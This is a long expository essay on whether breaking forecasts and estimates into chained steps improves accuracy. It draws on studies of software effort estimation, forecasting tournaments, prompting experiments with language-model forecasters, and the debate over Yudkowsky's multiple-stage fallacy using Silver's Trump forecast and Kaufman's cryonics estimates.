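Jørgensen, in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, compared the two methods at the Norwegian branch of an international IT consultancy. Seven teams, each with an experienced project manager and one or two developers, estimated two of the company's projects from the written specifications. The teams didn't know that the projects had taken 1,340 and 766 hours. Four teams estimated the larger project bottom-up and the smaller one top-down, and the other three did the reverse. On the larger project, the average error was 23% for bottom-up estimates and 45% for top-down ones. On the smaller project,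 the figures were 31% and 55%.

Seven teams are too few to show which method is generally better, and Jørgensen ran no significance tests. But the results for each team suggest when each method works.

| Team | Bottom-up error | Top-down error | Recalled a similar project and its hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 75% | No |
| 2 | 21% | 25% | No |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | Yes |
| 4 | 12% | 109% | No |
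| 5 | 52% | 64% | No |
| 6 | 1% | 60% | No |
| 7 | 40% | 12% | Yes |

All five teams that couldn't recall how many hours a similar project took estimated more accurately bottom-up, while both teams that could were more accurate top-down. Each team used the two methods on different projects, so differences between the projects may explain some of this result. The pattern still fits MacGregor and Armstrong's view that decomposition should help when the target is hard to judge directly.

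The conditions also favored bottom-up estimates. Teams had about 90 minutes for them and 60 for top-down estimates, and most weren't used to working top-down. The company's database of past projects was so hard to search that nobody found a comparable project in it. Top-down estimates might have been much better at a company with a good database.

A bottom-up estimate leaves out any task that the team forgets. If a project consists of ten tasks of 100 hours each and the team forgets two, its estimate will be 800 hours instead of 1,000, even if it judges the other eight perfectly. The hours recorded for a finished project include unplanned work. Jørgensen suggests that forgetting tasks may have helped the bottom-up estimates in this experiment. Ten of the 14 estimates were too high, so leaving something out would often have brought them closer to the actual hours. Forgetting tasks would make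 estimates worse on projects that people tend to underestimate.

When people don't forget anything, splitting up a task tends to raise the estimate, as it did for most of MacGregor and Armstrong's quantities. In one experiment, two groups predicted how long six small office jobs, such as delivering letters and proofreading, would take. Each group gave a single total for three of the jobs and separate predictions for the other three. The separate predictions added up to 9% or 10% too much, while the single totals were 2% and 5% too high. In a second experiment, where people tended to underestimate, the separate predictions were at most 8% too low, while the single totals were 13% and 26% too low. Decomposition raised the predictions in both experiments, but made them more accurate only in the second, where the single totals had been too low.

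Other evidence from software is mixed. Connolly and Dean (1997) asked advanced programming students to estimate how long they would take to complete whole projects and the subtasks within them (*Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*). Decomposition improved accuracy in only one of their two experiments, according to Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*. Jørgensen also cites an experiment in which professionals who worked bottom-up were more overoptimistic than those who worked top-down, and another in which an expert who compared whole projects did better than the experts who broke them down.

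Connolly and Dean found that decomposition did not reduce overconfidence. Students gave lower and upper limits for the time their projects would take, and each limit should have had only a 1% chance of being passed. About 2% of outcomes should therefore have fallen outside the limits, but almost half did. A procedure that encouraged students to set wider limits did help significantly. Jørgensen's professional teams were equally overconfident whether or not they decomposed their estimates. On average, they were 86% sure that their ranges contained the true number of hours, but they were right only 43% of the time.

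Even a complete list of well-judged tasks can produce a bad total if the estimator adds up the most likely times instead of the average times. Suppose each of ten tasks has a 70% chance of taking 10 hours and a 30% chance of taking 30. The most likely times add up to 100 hours, but each task takes 16 hours on average, so the project will take 160 on average. If the tasks are independent, the chance of finishing in 100 hours is less than 3%. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, call this mistake the summation fallacy, and their studies of professionals showed that it can bias predictions of time.

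In the review, Jørgensen recommends making both kinds of estimate, because they have different weaknesses. The estimator should make them independently, since the first number can pull the second towards it. If the two are far apart and accuracy matters, Jørgensen suggests getting more information or asking other experts. Otherwise, a simple average is enough.

### Geopolitical tournaments

Political forecasts are closer to probability chains because they usually concern whether something will happen. Much of what researchers know about improving them comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that won a forecasting tournament the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015.

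In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders, and the journalist Dan Gardner advise forecasters to break seemingly intractable problems into tractable parts. Some forecasters say they use short chains. One, discussing Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk, recalled using at most four steps for a question. This forecaster thought chains work in geopolitics because people overestimate the chance that something will happen and read too much into warning signs such as a clash between two countries.

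That explanation is consistent with the laboratory finding that people tend to overestimate the probability that several events will all happen. It also implies that chains help by lowering forecasts, so they would make forecasts less accurate where direct forecasts are already too low. But the explanation is testimony, and forecasters rarely learn what score they would have had without a particular method. Someone who uses chains, looks up how often similar events have happened and reads the news for hours can't tell from a good score which of these habits helped.

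The project's victory is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes it to several things at once: training, teams and prediction markets, groups of the best forecasters, and algorithms for combining forecasts.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested the training in *Developing expert political judgment* by randomly assigning forecasters to a course lasting less than an hour or to no training. Each year the forecasters could choose from 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The trained group's Brier scores were 6% to 12% better in each of the four years. In the second year, for example, the trained group averaged 0.34 and the untrained group 0.39 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. The researchers counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions,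 so differences in who dropped out may have affected the comparison.

This is good evidence that the course improved forecasts of real events, but weak evidence about the effect of decomposition, because none of the ten principles taught in the final version was to break a question into steps. The principles included finding comparison classes (groups of similar past events), updating forecasts when appropriate, and learning what powerful people want.

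In the first year, the researchers tried two courses. One covered topics such as comparison classes and averaging, while the other taught people to question assumptions, identify the main causes and think through the best and worst scenarios. The courses improved scores by similar amounts, 10% and 11%. Each may have taught something useful, or the gains may have come from something they shared, such as warnings about common biases. Training also seems to have made people work harder on each question. In the third year, trained forecasters made an average of 4.27 forecasts per question, while untrained ones made 1.90, and Chang and colleagues attribute part of that year's gain to this difference.

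In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Those who ticked "comparison classes" had the best scores. Judging an event by how often similar events have happened usually means treating it as a whole, so this result, if anything, favors direct estimates. But forecasters chose when to use each principle, and good comparison classes may be easier to find for easy questions. Forecasts marked "post-mortem analysis" had the worst scores, but Chang and colleagues point out that people usually do a post-mortem after a forecast has gone wrong, so the low scores don't show that reviewing mistakes makes people less accurate.

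Chang and colleagues call for experiments to find out which parts of the training work. Testing each part on a separate group would take a very large tournament. If advice about decomposition produced a fifth of the course's benefit, each group would need more than a thousand forecasters for an 80% chance of detecting it. The groups in their study had between 97 and 205.

A more efficient test would have the same people decompose some questions, chosen at random, and forecast the others directly, so that differences in skill would largely cancel out. The number of questions would still limit the test. Even under ideal conditions it would require about 130 unrelated chains, which would take up roughly a year's worth of tournament questions, and many of those questions, such as the one about the missile test, have no obvious steps to multiply.

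## Tests with language models as forecasters

Language models can supply the large samples that human tournaments lack, and they don't get tired or drop out. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 1,499 forecasting questions in less than a week and later looked up the answers, with an estimated error rate of about 5%. By comparison, forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had 100 to 150 questions a year. A researcher can also ask a model the same question directly and in parts, using separate conversations so that neither answer influences the other.

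Results from models may not carry over to people. Multiplying probabilities on paper helps people partly because they combine probabilities badly in their heads, whereas a model can write out the multiplication or use a calculator. Some models also reason only in the text they write, so if they have to answer with a single number, they can't reason first as a person could. Potash's contrasting findings for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 suggest that results may not even carry over from one model to another.

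### Multiplying and reasoning

In 2024, niplav had GPT-4 answer 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that resolved after April 2023. In the decomposed version, the model had to list events that were together necessary and sufficient for a "yes" and multiply their probabilities as a chain. The decomposed forecasts had an average log score of −0.206, compared with −0.439 for direct answers. These scores are equivalent to always giving 81% and 64%, respectively, to what actually happened. Niplav had put a 75% chance on direct answers doing better.

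But the direct prompt told GPT-4 to give only the probability, so the model couldn't reason in writing first. The other prompt required several lines of reasoning before the final number. The prompts also gave different example answers, 0.1 in the direct prompt and 0.47 in the worked example about bread, and either number could have influenced the forecasts. niplav thought that multiplying does push forecasts too low, but that the extra reasoning more than offsets this. If so, simply telling the model to think step by step might work even better, which niplav gave a 55% chance.

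Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested both kinds of instruction. They gave four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) 100 questions that resolved in December 2024, and compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, which didn't forbid reasoning. The decomposition prompt told the models to break the forecast into key events or factors, estimate a probability for each, and combine the probabilities while considering how they compound.

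That prompt made the Brier score worse by 0.007. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.004 better to 0.018 worse, so the experiment rules out a large gain but not a small one. Asking the models to reason step by step improved the score by 0.011, though this wasn't significant after a correction for the number of prompts. Schoenegger and colleagues compared each prompt only with the plain request, not with the other prompts, but the results fit niplav's guess that the reasoning helped GPT-4 more than the multiplication did.

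The decomposition prompt barely changed the average forecast (46.0%, compared with 45.3% for the plain request). Multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain steps would normally have lowered it, so the models may have listed factors and then chosen a number by judgment. If so, the experiment tested the advice to decompose more than it tested multiplying a chain of probabilities.

More elaborate procedures did worse. One prompt, which told the models to start from a prior probability and update it for each new piece of information, worsened the Brier score by 0.030. Another, written by experienced forecasters, asked for the odds of the event, then the odds given each of two or three related statements, and then a final answer. It worsened the score by 0.023. Both effects were significant in the main analysis. Splitting the period before the deadline into intervals improved the score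 by 0.008, and a general instruction to break the question into smaller parts worsened it by 0.008, but either effect could easily be due to chance.

Newer models usually reason before answering, even when they aren't asked to. So a chain now has to be more accurate than a forecast that already involved some reasoning, which is a harder test than the one in 2024.

### Sub-questions and extra research

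Bosse and colleagues tested decomposition under more favorable conditions, with newer models that could search the web. They drew 500 of their 1,499 questions at random and had an agent write three to five sub-questions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions without access to the main question. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question using the original research on it, the sub-question forecasts, and the research behind those forecasts. In the comparison condition, it had only the original research.

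The Brier score improved from 0.141 (95% interval 0.122 to 0.161) to 0.132 (0.115 to 0.149). Bosse and colleagues call this improvement significant, but when they repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of the resamples, just short of the usual 95% threshold even for a one-sided test.

This procedure didn't multiply the sub-forecasts. The final prompt told Gemini to use them if they were helpful, but not to anchor on them too much. The instructions asked for informative and varied questions, which didn't have to describe events that were all necessary for the outcome. For example, to forecast whether a new rocket will fly by December, an agent might ask whether the regulator will grant a license and whether a rival's rocket will fly first. Both answers would be useful, but multiplying their probabilities wouldn't give the probability of a launch.

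The forecasts with sub-questions also drew on more research, which GPT-5 did two days after the original research. Extra effort can improve forecasts without decomposition. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) ran a GPT-5.1 forecaster ten times on each question and averaged the answers, which improved the Brier score by 6.6%. The gain from sub-questions was 6.4%. These figures come from different models and questions, but they show that a gain of this size isn't evidence for decomposition unless the direct forecaster gets the same resources.

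### The base-rate trap

About 29% of Bosse and colleagues' questions resolved "yes", but the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%. When forecasts are too high on average, any method that lowers them can improve the score, even if it adds no information about any question.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 40 of the events a 70% chance, and 20 of those happen. It gives the other 60 a 20% chance, and nine of those happen. The average forecast is 40%, but 29% of the events happen. The Brier score is 0.194.

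If every forecast included a useless step that was certain to happen, but the model mistakenly gave that step a 70% chance and multiplied, a forecast of 70% would fall to 49% and one of 20% to 14%. The Brier score would improve to 0.177. This gain is almost twice as large as the one from sub-questions, although the model would be exactly as good as before at telling which events are more likely.

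The improvement from multiplying by 0.7 depends on how the questions are worded. If each question instead asks whether the event will fail to happen, 71 of the 100 answers are "yes", and the original forecasts become 30% and 80%. Multiplying these by 0.7 makes the score much worse.

| Version of the questions | Answers that are "yes" | Brier score without the useless step | Brier score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
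| Will it happen? | 29 of 100 | 0.194 | 0.177 |
| Will it fail to happen? | 71 of 100 | 0.194 | 0.261 |

A comparison that uses only the first version would wrongly suggest that the chain improves judgment. Many sets of forecasting questions have this problem, because people tend to ask whether something new will happen, and usually it doesn't. Bosse and colleagues note that about 30% of the yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes", and that their own questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no".

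Their analysis suggests that something similar may explain the gain from sub-questions. They split the Brier score into a penalty for poor calibration and a reward, called refinement, for separating events that happen from events that don't. With sub-questions, the calibration penalty fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but refinement also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083, so the whole gain came from better calibration.

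Lowering every forecast could have produced about the same gain as the sub-questions. If forecasts are too high by 10 percentage points on average, subtracting 10 points from each improves the Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01. The models' forecasts were 8 to 13 points too high, so the gain would be between 0.006 and 0.016, compared with 0.009 from the sub-questions. We can't tell from the calibration penalty whether the sub-questions lowered the forecasts or corrected them in some subtler way. The direct forecasts were also poorly calibrated on these 500 questions. On the full set, the same pair of models had a penalty of only 0.013, which would have left less to correct.

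The trap could also explain some of the gain in the GPT-4 test, since those questions came from Metaculus and multiplication tends to lower forecasts. It probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the log score improves by 0.04 in the example with the useless step, while GPT-4's improved by 0.23.

### Combining and choosing the parts

Testing whether a formula combines parts better than a model's judgment requires keeping the parts the same and changing only how they are combined. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, although their system doesn't multiply the probabilities of successive steps. It starts from a base probability, calculated from a statistical model where possible, and then multiplies the odds by a number for each relevant factor that the calculation left out. For example, a base probability of 20% means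 odds of 0.25. If one factor doubles the odds and another raises them by half, they become 0.75, or a probability of 43%. These multipliers can be above or below 1, so adding factors doesn't automatically lower the forecast as adding steps to a chain does.

The whole system did better than an ordinary search agent. With GPT-5.4, for instance, it improved the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. But much of its advantage may come from its calculations. A standard formula can be used to calculate the chance that a share price will pass a threshold, based on how much the price usually moves, but no such formula exists for most political questions.

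Cao and colleagues then compared ways of combining the factors on 37 questions. Multiplying the odds gave a Brier score of 0.0764, adding and subtracting percentage points gave 0.0807, and letting the model weigh the factors in prose gave 0.0815. These differences are too small to mean much with so few questions. If one method gives 60% to an event that doesn't happen and another gives it 40%, that alone makes their average scores over 37 questions differ by 0.005.

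Multiplying odds compounds overstated effects when the factors point the same way. If three multipliers should each be 1.2 but a forecaster sets each at 1.5, a base probability of 20% rises to 46% instead of 30%. When another language model compared the factors in GPT-5.4's share-price forecasts with later events, it judged that GPT-5.4 had overstated their effects much more often than it had understated them.

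The accuracy of a chained estimate depends on how well a model judges the connections between events. ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores forecasts of real events as they resolve, tests this indirectly with combination questions. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about two cities, which might ask for the probability that it will rain in both and the probability that it will rain in one but not the other. The model's score is its average Brier score over these parts.

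Suppose each city has a 50% chance of rain, and there is a 40% chance of rain in both. Then there is a 10% chance of rain in only the first, a 10% chance in only the second, and a 40% chance in neither. A model that treats the cities as independent gives each of these four combinations 25%, and its expected Brier score is 0.19 instead of the best possible 0.165. But a model that recognizes that rain in the two cities is related and misjudges the chance of rain can score just as badly. To find out whether multiplying would help, a researcher would also need to ask the model separately how likely rain is in the second city if it rains in the first. The base-rate trap also applies to combination questions, because exactly one of the four combinations happens and so only a quarter of the answers are "yes".

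Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's forecasts for related ForecastBench questions often contradicted one another. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite didn't always add up to 1. Moving the forecasts to the closest consistent set improved the Brier score by 2.8%, in line with the proof that Collins and colleagues cite for rules of addition. Training a second model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them improved the score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning. The researchers checked opposites, sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, and events that imply one another, but not the probability that two events both happen.

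Splitting a question also helps only if the parts capture what the forecast depends on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the factual questions on which repeated forecasts of the same event would differ. The researchers then compared these predictions with the points on which the forecasts actually disagreed. One of the prompts asked for a decomposition, and the main results pool it with the others.

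They put similar questions from the two lists into groups. For 59 college basketball games, 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with 39.2% if the questions had been shuffled between the lists at random. For 15 Metaculus events, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. For example, on whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, both lists covered the airline's cash and debts and the demand for air travel. But only the list from the actual forecasts included the bankruptcy of a rival, Spirit Airlines, which the forecasting model had found by searching the web. The model that predicted the disagreements saw only the question.

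A chain built from the predicted questions would therefore have left out a point on which those forecasts differed. Its steps could still be useful, because forecasts can agree about a step and all be wrong. The predicted questions also tended to be vaguer than the real disagreements, and asking for more specific ones narrowed the gap for the basketball games from 25 to 16 percentage points. Reber and colleagues didn't test whether better sub-questions lead to more accurate forecasts.

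### What a clean test would hold constant

A clean test of multiplication would give one model the same questions, research and computing effort under three conditions:

- The model reasons freely and gives one probability.
- It lists the necessary steps, estimates each step's probability given the earlier ones, and then gives a final probability by its own judgment.
- A program multiplies the probabilities from that same list.

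Comparing the first two conditions would show whether listing steps helps. Comparing the last two would show whether multiplying helps, because the steps and their probabilities would be identical. niplav's test changed both the amount of reasoning and the method of combination, and Bosse and colleagues' test changed the amount of research.

The researchers would also have to deal with the base-rate trap. They could use one set of questions to learn how far each method's forecasts are too high or too low, correct for that, and compare the corrected forecasts on a second set. If a chain's advantage disappeared after the correction, that advantage had come from lowering the forecasts in general. The correction can also make forecasts less accurate, so the researchers should report scores with and without it. In Yuan and colleagues' data, a standard correction of this kind made the Brier score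 1.7% worse.

Detecting a small difference takes many questions, even when everything else is constant. If the two methods' scores differ from question to question as much as they seem to have in Bosse and colleagues' experiment, a gain of 0.009 would need about 1,600 questions to have an 80% chance of being detected. That is slightly more questions than their system wrote in six days.

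## The charge that long chains of probabilities come out too low

In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, from the summer "free-for-all" to the party convention. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which made his chance of the nomination about 2%. By mid-March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six. Two more stages at 50% each would have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at about 74%, and he won the nomination.

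That month Yudkowsky used Silver's forecast to illustrate what he named the multiple-stage fallacy: listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to reach a misleadingly small number. He advised people never to reason this way. His other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman agreed that people can mislead themselves like this, but denied that he had done so and defended the method in general.

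### What Silver's forecast can show

Trump's nomination is some evidence against a 2% forecast, though it can't refute the forecast by itself. Silver later suggested that he should have started from a probability of 10% to 12%, a claim Wang (2016) discusses in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*. The nomination was six times as likely if the right probability was 12% rather than 2%. But Yudkowsky chose this forecast after it had gone wrong. A forecaster who correctly gives fifty unrelated outsiders a 2% chance each should expect one of them to win, and people are more likely to write about that forecast than about the other 49.

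The case also doesn't show that multiplying caused the error. Yudkowsky concedes that a low probability might have been reasonable in advance. The Washington Times (2016) reported that in May 2016 Silver recalled giving Trump 5% early on and said it had been fair to be skeptical. A pundit could easily have arrived at 5% without using the six stages. Silver attributed his error to not having built a real statistical model, and Wang agreed.

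The gap between 25% and 74% is more useful, because it concerns the later steps of the chain. Both numbers could have been right, because in August Silver had to average over all the ways Trump might get through four stages, including barely surviving them, and by March traders knew how he had done it. But if 25% was the right average, later news could have raised it to 74% in at most about a third of cases, since a 34% chance of reaching 74% already accounts for the full 25% (0.34 × 0.74 ≈ 0.25). So the market price is moderate evidence that Silver's last two probabilities were too low.

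According to *Did data journalism lose*, a post on the same site as Wang's, Republican rules favored Trump once he had lasted until January, and his nomination was nearly inevitable by early February. A forecaster estimating the later stages in August could also have considered how those rules would help a candidate who was still ahead.

### Imagining that the earlier steps have happened

Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged Trump's chances in the later stages by how Trump looked in August, rather than by how he would look after getting through the earlier stages. If so, the mistake was in the probabilities Silver multiplied, since the product rule is a theorem.

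By the same theorem, using unconditional probabilities makes the product too low if early successes make later ones more likely, and too high if they make later ones less likely. A candidate who spends all his money winning Iowa, for example, may have none left for the other states, but in an election early wins probably help later ones more than they hurt. The theorem doesn't show how often forecasters make this mistake, and Yudkowsky only guessed at what Silver had been thinking.

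Kaufman did not make this mistake, at least not knowingly. He explained in a footnote to his original estimate, *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), that each probability assumed none of the earlier failures had happened. For instance, his probability that the cryonics company would go out of business covered only futures in which society had not collapsed.

Yudkowsky's second complaint was that even people who know they should assume the earlier steps happened may change their minds too little, because imagining a surprise affects them less than seeing it.

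Suppose a forecaster in August thinks there is a 90% chance that Trump is an ordinary protest candidate, who would pass each stage with probability 0.4, and a 10% chance that he is much stronger than he looks and would pass each with probability 0.95. His chance of passing the first stage is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 46%. But each success makes it more likely that he is the stronger kind, and after four successes that probability has risen from 10% to 78%.

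The table shows the forecaster's estimate for each stage if she doesn't update on the imagined successes, updates half as much as she should, or updates fully.

| Stage | No updating | Half the right amount | Full updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| 3 | 46% | 53% | 61% |
| 4 | 46% | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 46% | 64% | 83% |
| 6 | 46% | 67% | 89% |
| All six | 0.9% | 3.0% | 7.7% |

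The forecaster who updates halfway makes no glaring mistake at any stage, but her final answer is too low by a factor of 2.6. With these invented inputs and full updating, Trump has a 7.7% chance at the start and a 74% chance once he has passed four stages, so a low forecast in August and a high one in March can follow from the same beliefs.

The forecaster can do this calculation without imagining any surprises by multiplying the six steps separately for each kind of candidate, then averaging the results, weighted by how likely each kind is. This gives 0.9 × 0.4⁶ + 0.1 × 0.95⁶, or 7.7%. The method combines a chain with conditioned assessment, and it works only if she thinks of the right scenarios. Nearly all of the 7.7% comes from the unlikely scenario, the strong candidate, so the total falls to 4.1% if she gives that scenario a 5% chance instead of 10%.

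### Experiments on supposing and learning

Yudkowsky's second complaint has some experimental support. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) asked 60 Princeton students about swing states in the 1992 presidential election. One group watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a state, then judged the probability that he got the same result in a second state. Another group made the same judgment after only supposing the first result. A third judged the second state without hearing about the first.

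The students who heard nothing gave an average of 0.51. Supposing the result raised the average only to 0.53, while learning it raised the average to 0.64. The two results matched in 60% of the pairs, so the students who supposed were about seven percentage points too low on average, and those who learned were about four too high. If a forecaster made the same relative error as the students who supposed on five conditional steps in a row, the product would be too low by almost half.

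That extrapolation goes well beyond the data. Each group had only 20 students, who answered five questions about a single election, and nobody had to suppose more than one thing at a time. In two further experiments with cards showing animals and colors, students were again less accurate when they supposed than when they learned. But their average answers were nearly identical either way, so those experiments show more error but don't show that it runs in one direction.

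A larger experiment found a smaller effect. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, told 450 people that a computer had picked one of two bags with different mixtures of blue and orange balls, and asked how likely each bag was, given the color of one ball. People who saw the ball were wrong by an average of 7.2 percentage points. People who had to imagine a particular color were wrong by 4 points more, and they responded less to the evidence. If a blue ball is four times as likely to come from one bag as from the other, the right probability for the first bag is 80%. At the estimated response rates, people would say about 74% after seeing the ball and 71% after imagining it.

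A third group considered both colors side by side before the draw. This removed the extra error when the two colors were equally informative, but not when one was more informative. So it may help to judge a step twice, once assuming the earlier step succeeded and once assuming it failed. The experiment gives less reason to expect a benefit when success would be far more informative than failure, as it would be for an outsider like Trump.

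Judging both colors in advance was less accurate than judging after the draw. Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists to compare the two, and only one expected this result. Fourteen expected judging in advance to be more accurate, and 23 expected no significant difference.

A long chain is harder to judge than either of these tasks, because its sixth step requires a person to suppose five things at once. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) models this difficulty formally. In the model, a person who can't reason from hypothetical events treats related events as if they were unrelated, and can't update correctly when more than one event is hypothetical. These results follow mathematically from the model's assumptions, but how closely real forecasters resemble that person is still an empirical question.

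Kaufman accepts this objection as a real downside of the method and a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He had tried to allow for it. For example, he gave a low probability to the worry that running a revived mind on a computer would be too expensive, since a world that had got so far would probably have cheap, powerful computers. But a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that there was much more to revise. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that everything would go well in freezing a person and keeping them frozen. If it did go well, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later failures less likely too. Checking about 30 probabilities for such effects is daunting.

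### AronT's argument about disagreement

The blogger AronT (2023), in *Multiple stages of fallacy*, argues that chains come out low mainly because people update too little, and that people exaggerate the importance of routes the chain leaves out. One reason people update too little is that the same habits of thought influence several steps. Someone who expects technology to advance smoothly, for example, will tend to doubt every step that requires a sudden change. Imagining that one such step has happened should weaken that expectation, but people usually revise only the particular prediction.

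AronT's other reason is that people often build chains because somebody disagrees with them. If the first three steps happen, they are evidence for the opponent's view of the world, even if the skeptic still can't see why that view is right. AronT compares this to a trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even with a separate reason for doing so.

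The invented forecast for Trump has the same structure. The "strong candidate" scenario can represent the possibility that the skeptic's opponent is right about everything, and each imagined success makes it more probable. The increase is larger if the opponent predicted the steps in advance. If the opponent only called each step possible, the skeptic learns little about who has the better theory when a step happens.

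AronT also cites a mathematical result about logical inductors, which are idealized reasoners that keep improving the probabilities they give to logical statements. Suppose a simple process generates a sequence of statements, all consistent with what the reasoner takes for granted. As the sequence gets longer, the probability that the reasoner gives to the next statement, assuming all the earlier ones, approaches 1. Because the result describes only the limit, it can't be used to work out the probability at the sixth step of a six-step chain, or how far people fall short of the ideal. The experiments on supposing are still the strongest support for AronT's view. AronT also reports correlations among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, but advises readers to give them almost no weight.

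### Routes that the list leaves out

Even if the probability of every step is judged perfectly, their product is too low when the outcome can happen without one of the steps, as when a neighbor drops off the bread. The size of the error varies by case. Yudkowsky thought that leaving out alternative routes had played no critical role in Silver's forecast, though he had often seen it matter elsewhere.

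AronT concedes that the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of steps. Five steps that can each happen or not give 32 combinations. But AronT judges that for most arguments of this kind, the outcome is unlikely unless nearly all the steps happen, so the other 31 combinations contribute little. AronT gives no data for this judgment.

Leaving out an unlikely route to success can matter when the chain's own probability is also tiny. Kaufman's cryonics chain assumed that a revived person would run as a computer simulation. He dismissed physical revival because the chemicals that protect the body during freezing are toxic, and put its chance at under 0.1%. By 2012 his chain gave about 0.07%. Physical revival could more than double that total if the 0.1% figure covered the whole route, but it would add almost nothing if the figure was the chance of overcoming the toxicity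 once everything else had gone well.

### Cautious numbers and added stages

Yudkowsky also argued that people avoid probabilities near 0 and 1, so anyone can push an estimate towards zero by breaking it into enough stages. To match the market's 74%, Silver would have needed about 90% for Trump getting enough delegates and 80% for winning the convention. Those figures would have sounded overconfident in August, particularly to readers who knew that people's 90% predictions often come true less than 90% of the time.

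The marble experiment and Costello and Watts's noise model support the claim that people pull probabilities towards 0.5. But this makes a chain's product too low only when most of its steps are likely, and readers are sometimes right to distrust a forecaster's 90%.

Any such habit lowers the final probability more as stages are added. In principle, splitting a step changes nothing, since a step with a probability of 0.81 can become two steps at 0.9 each. But someone who would give the original step 0.81 and gives each half 0.8 ends up with 0.64. A commenter on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* calculated that if people refuse to go above 99% for any step, they can't give a process with a hundred steps more than 37%.

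Listing alternative routes to an outcome has the opposite effect. The same commenter noted that if people refuse to go below 1% for any of a hundred independent routes to an outcome, its total probability is at least 63%. If people put each of five independent routes at 25% instead of 5%, an error as large as the students made with rare marbles, the total rises from 23% to 76%. People seldom calculate such totals. An advocate is more likely to say that something could happen in many ways and let the listener guess the total.

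The habit that makes estimates too low for a chain of steps towards disaster can also make disaster look too likely when the steps are years of survival, since failure in any one year is enough. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger's low estimate of that risk, gives an example. If humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and someone gives every year a 99% chance because it feels reasonable, the chance of disaster comes to 63%. That result doesn't depend on evidence about any particular year.

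Yudkowsky added that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages, but he gave no evidence about how often this happens. Kaufman denied having any such motive. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), he set his threshold for signing up at a 1 in 33 chance of revival, because cryonics cost about $300 a year and he would have paid about $10,000 a year if revival were certain. He later wrote that he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the chain had come out above the threshold.

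He did admit that his first list had a related flaw. It contained many categories called "other", which named nothing in particular that could go wrong but together gave a 75% chance of failure. These alone divided his estimate by four. He later removed most of this probability, along with steps he thought very likely to succeed.

### Six estimates from the same list

On a bus ride in December 2012, Kaufman asked five other people to estimate the probability of each item on a revised list of 24 ways cryonics could fail (*More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, 2012). Everyone was supposed to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded. One person's answers gave cryonics a 65% chance of working, and the others' gave it about 20%, 11%, 4% and 2%. Kaufman's own answers gave it a 1 in 1,500 chance.

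A 24-step chain therefore doesn't have to produce a tiny number. The most optimistic person was willing to give very high probabilities, with a geometric mean of 98% per step. Kaufman's total was low partly because he thought there was a 95% chance that current freezing methods fail to preserve everything necessary, a belief he based largely on a neuroscientist's online comment. If he had said 35%, as one of the others did, his total would have been 13 times as high, or about 1 in 115.

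The rest of his chain is more open to Yudkowsky's objection. The other 23 steps had a combined probability of about 1.3%, or a geometric mean of 83% per step. If the right average was 93%, their combined probability should have been 19%. A difference of ten percentage points per step is hard to notice, and arguing about any one step would barely change the combined probability.

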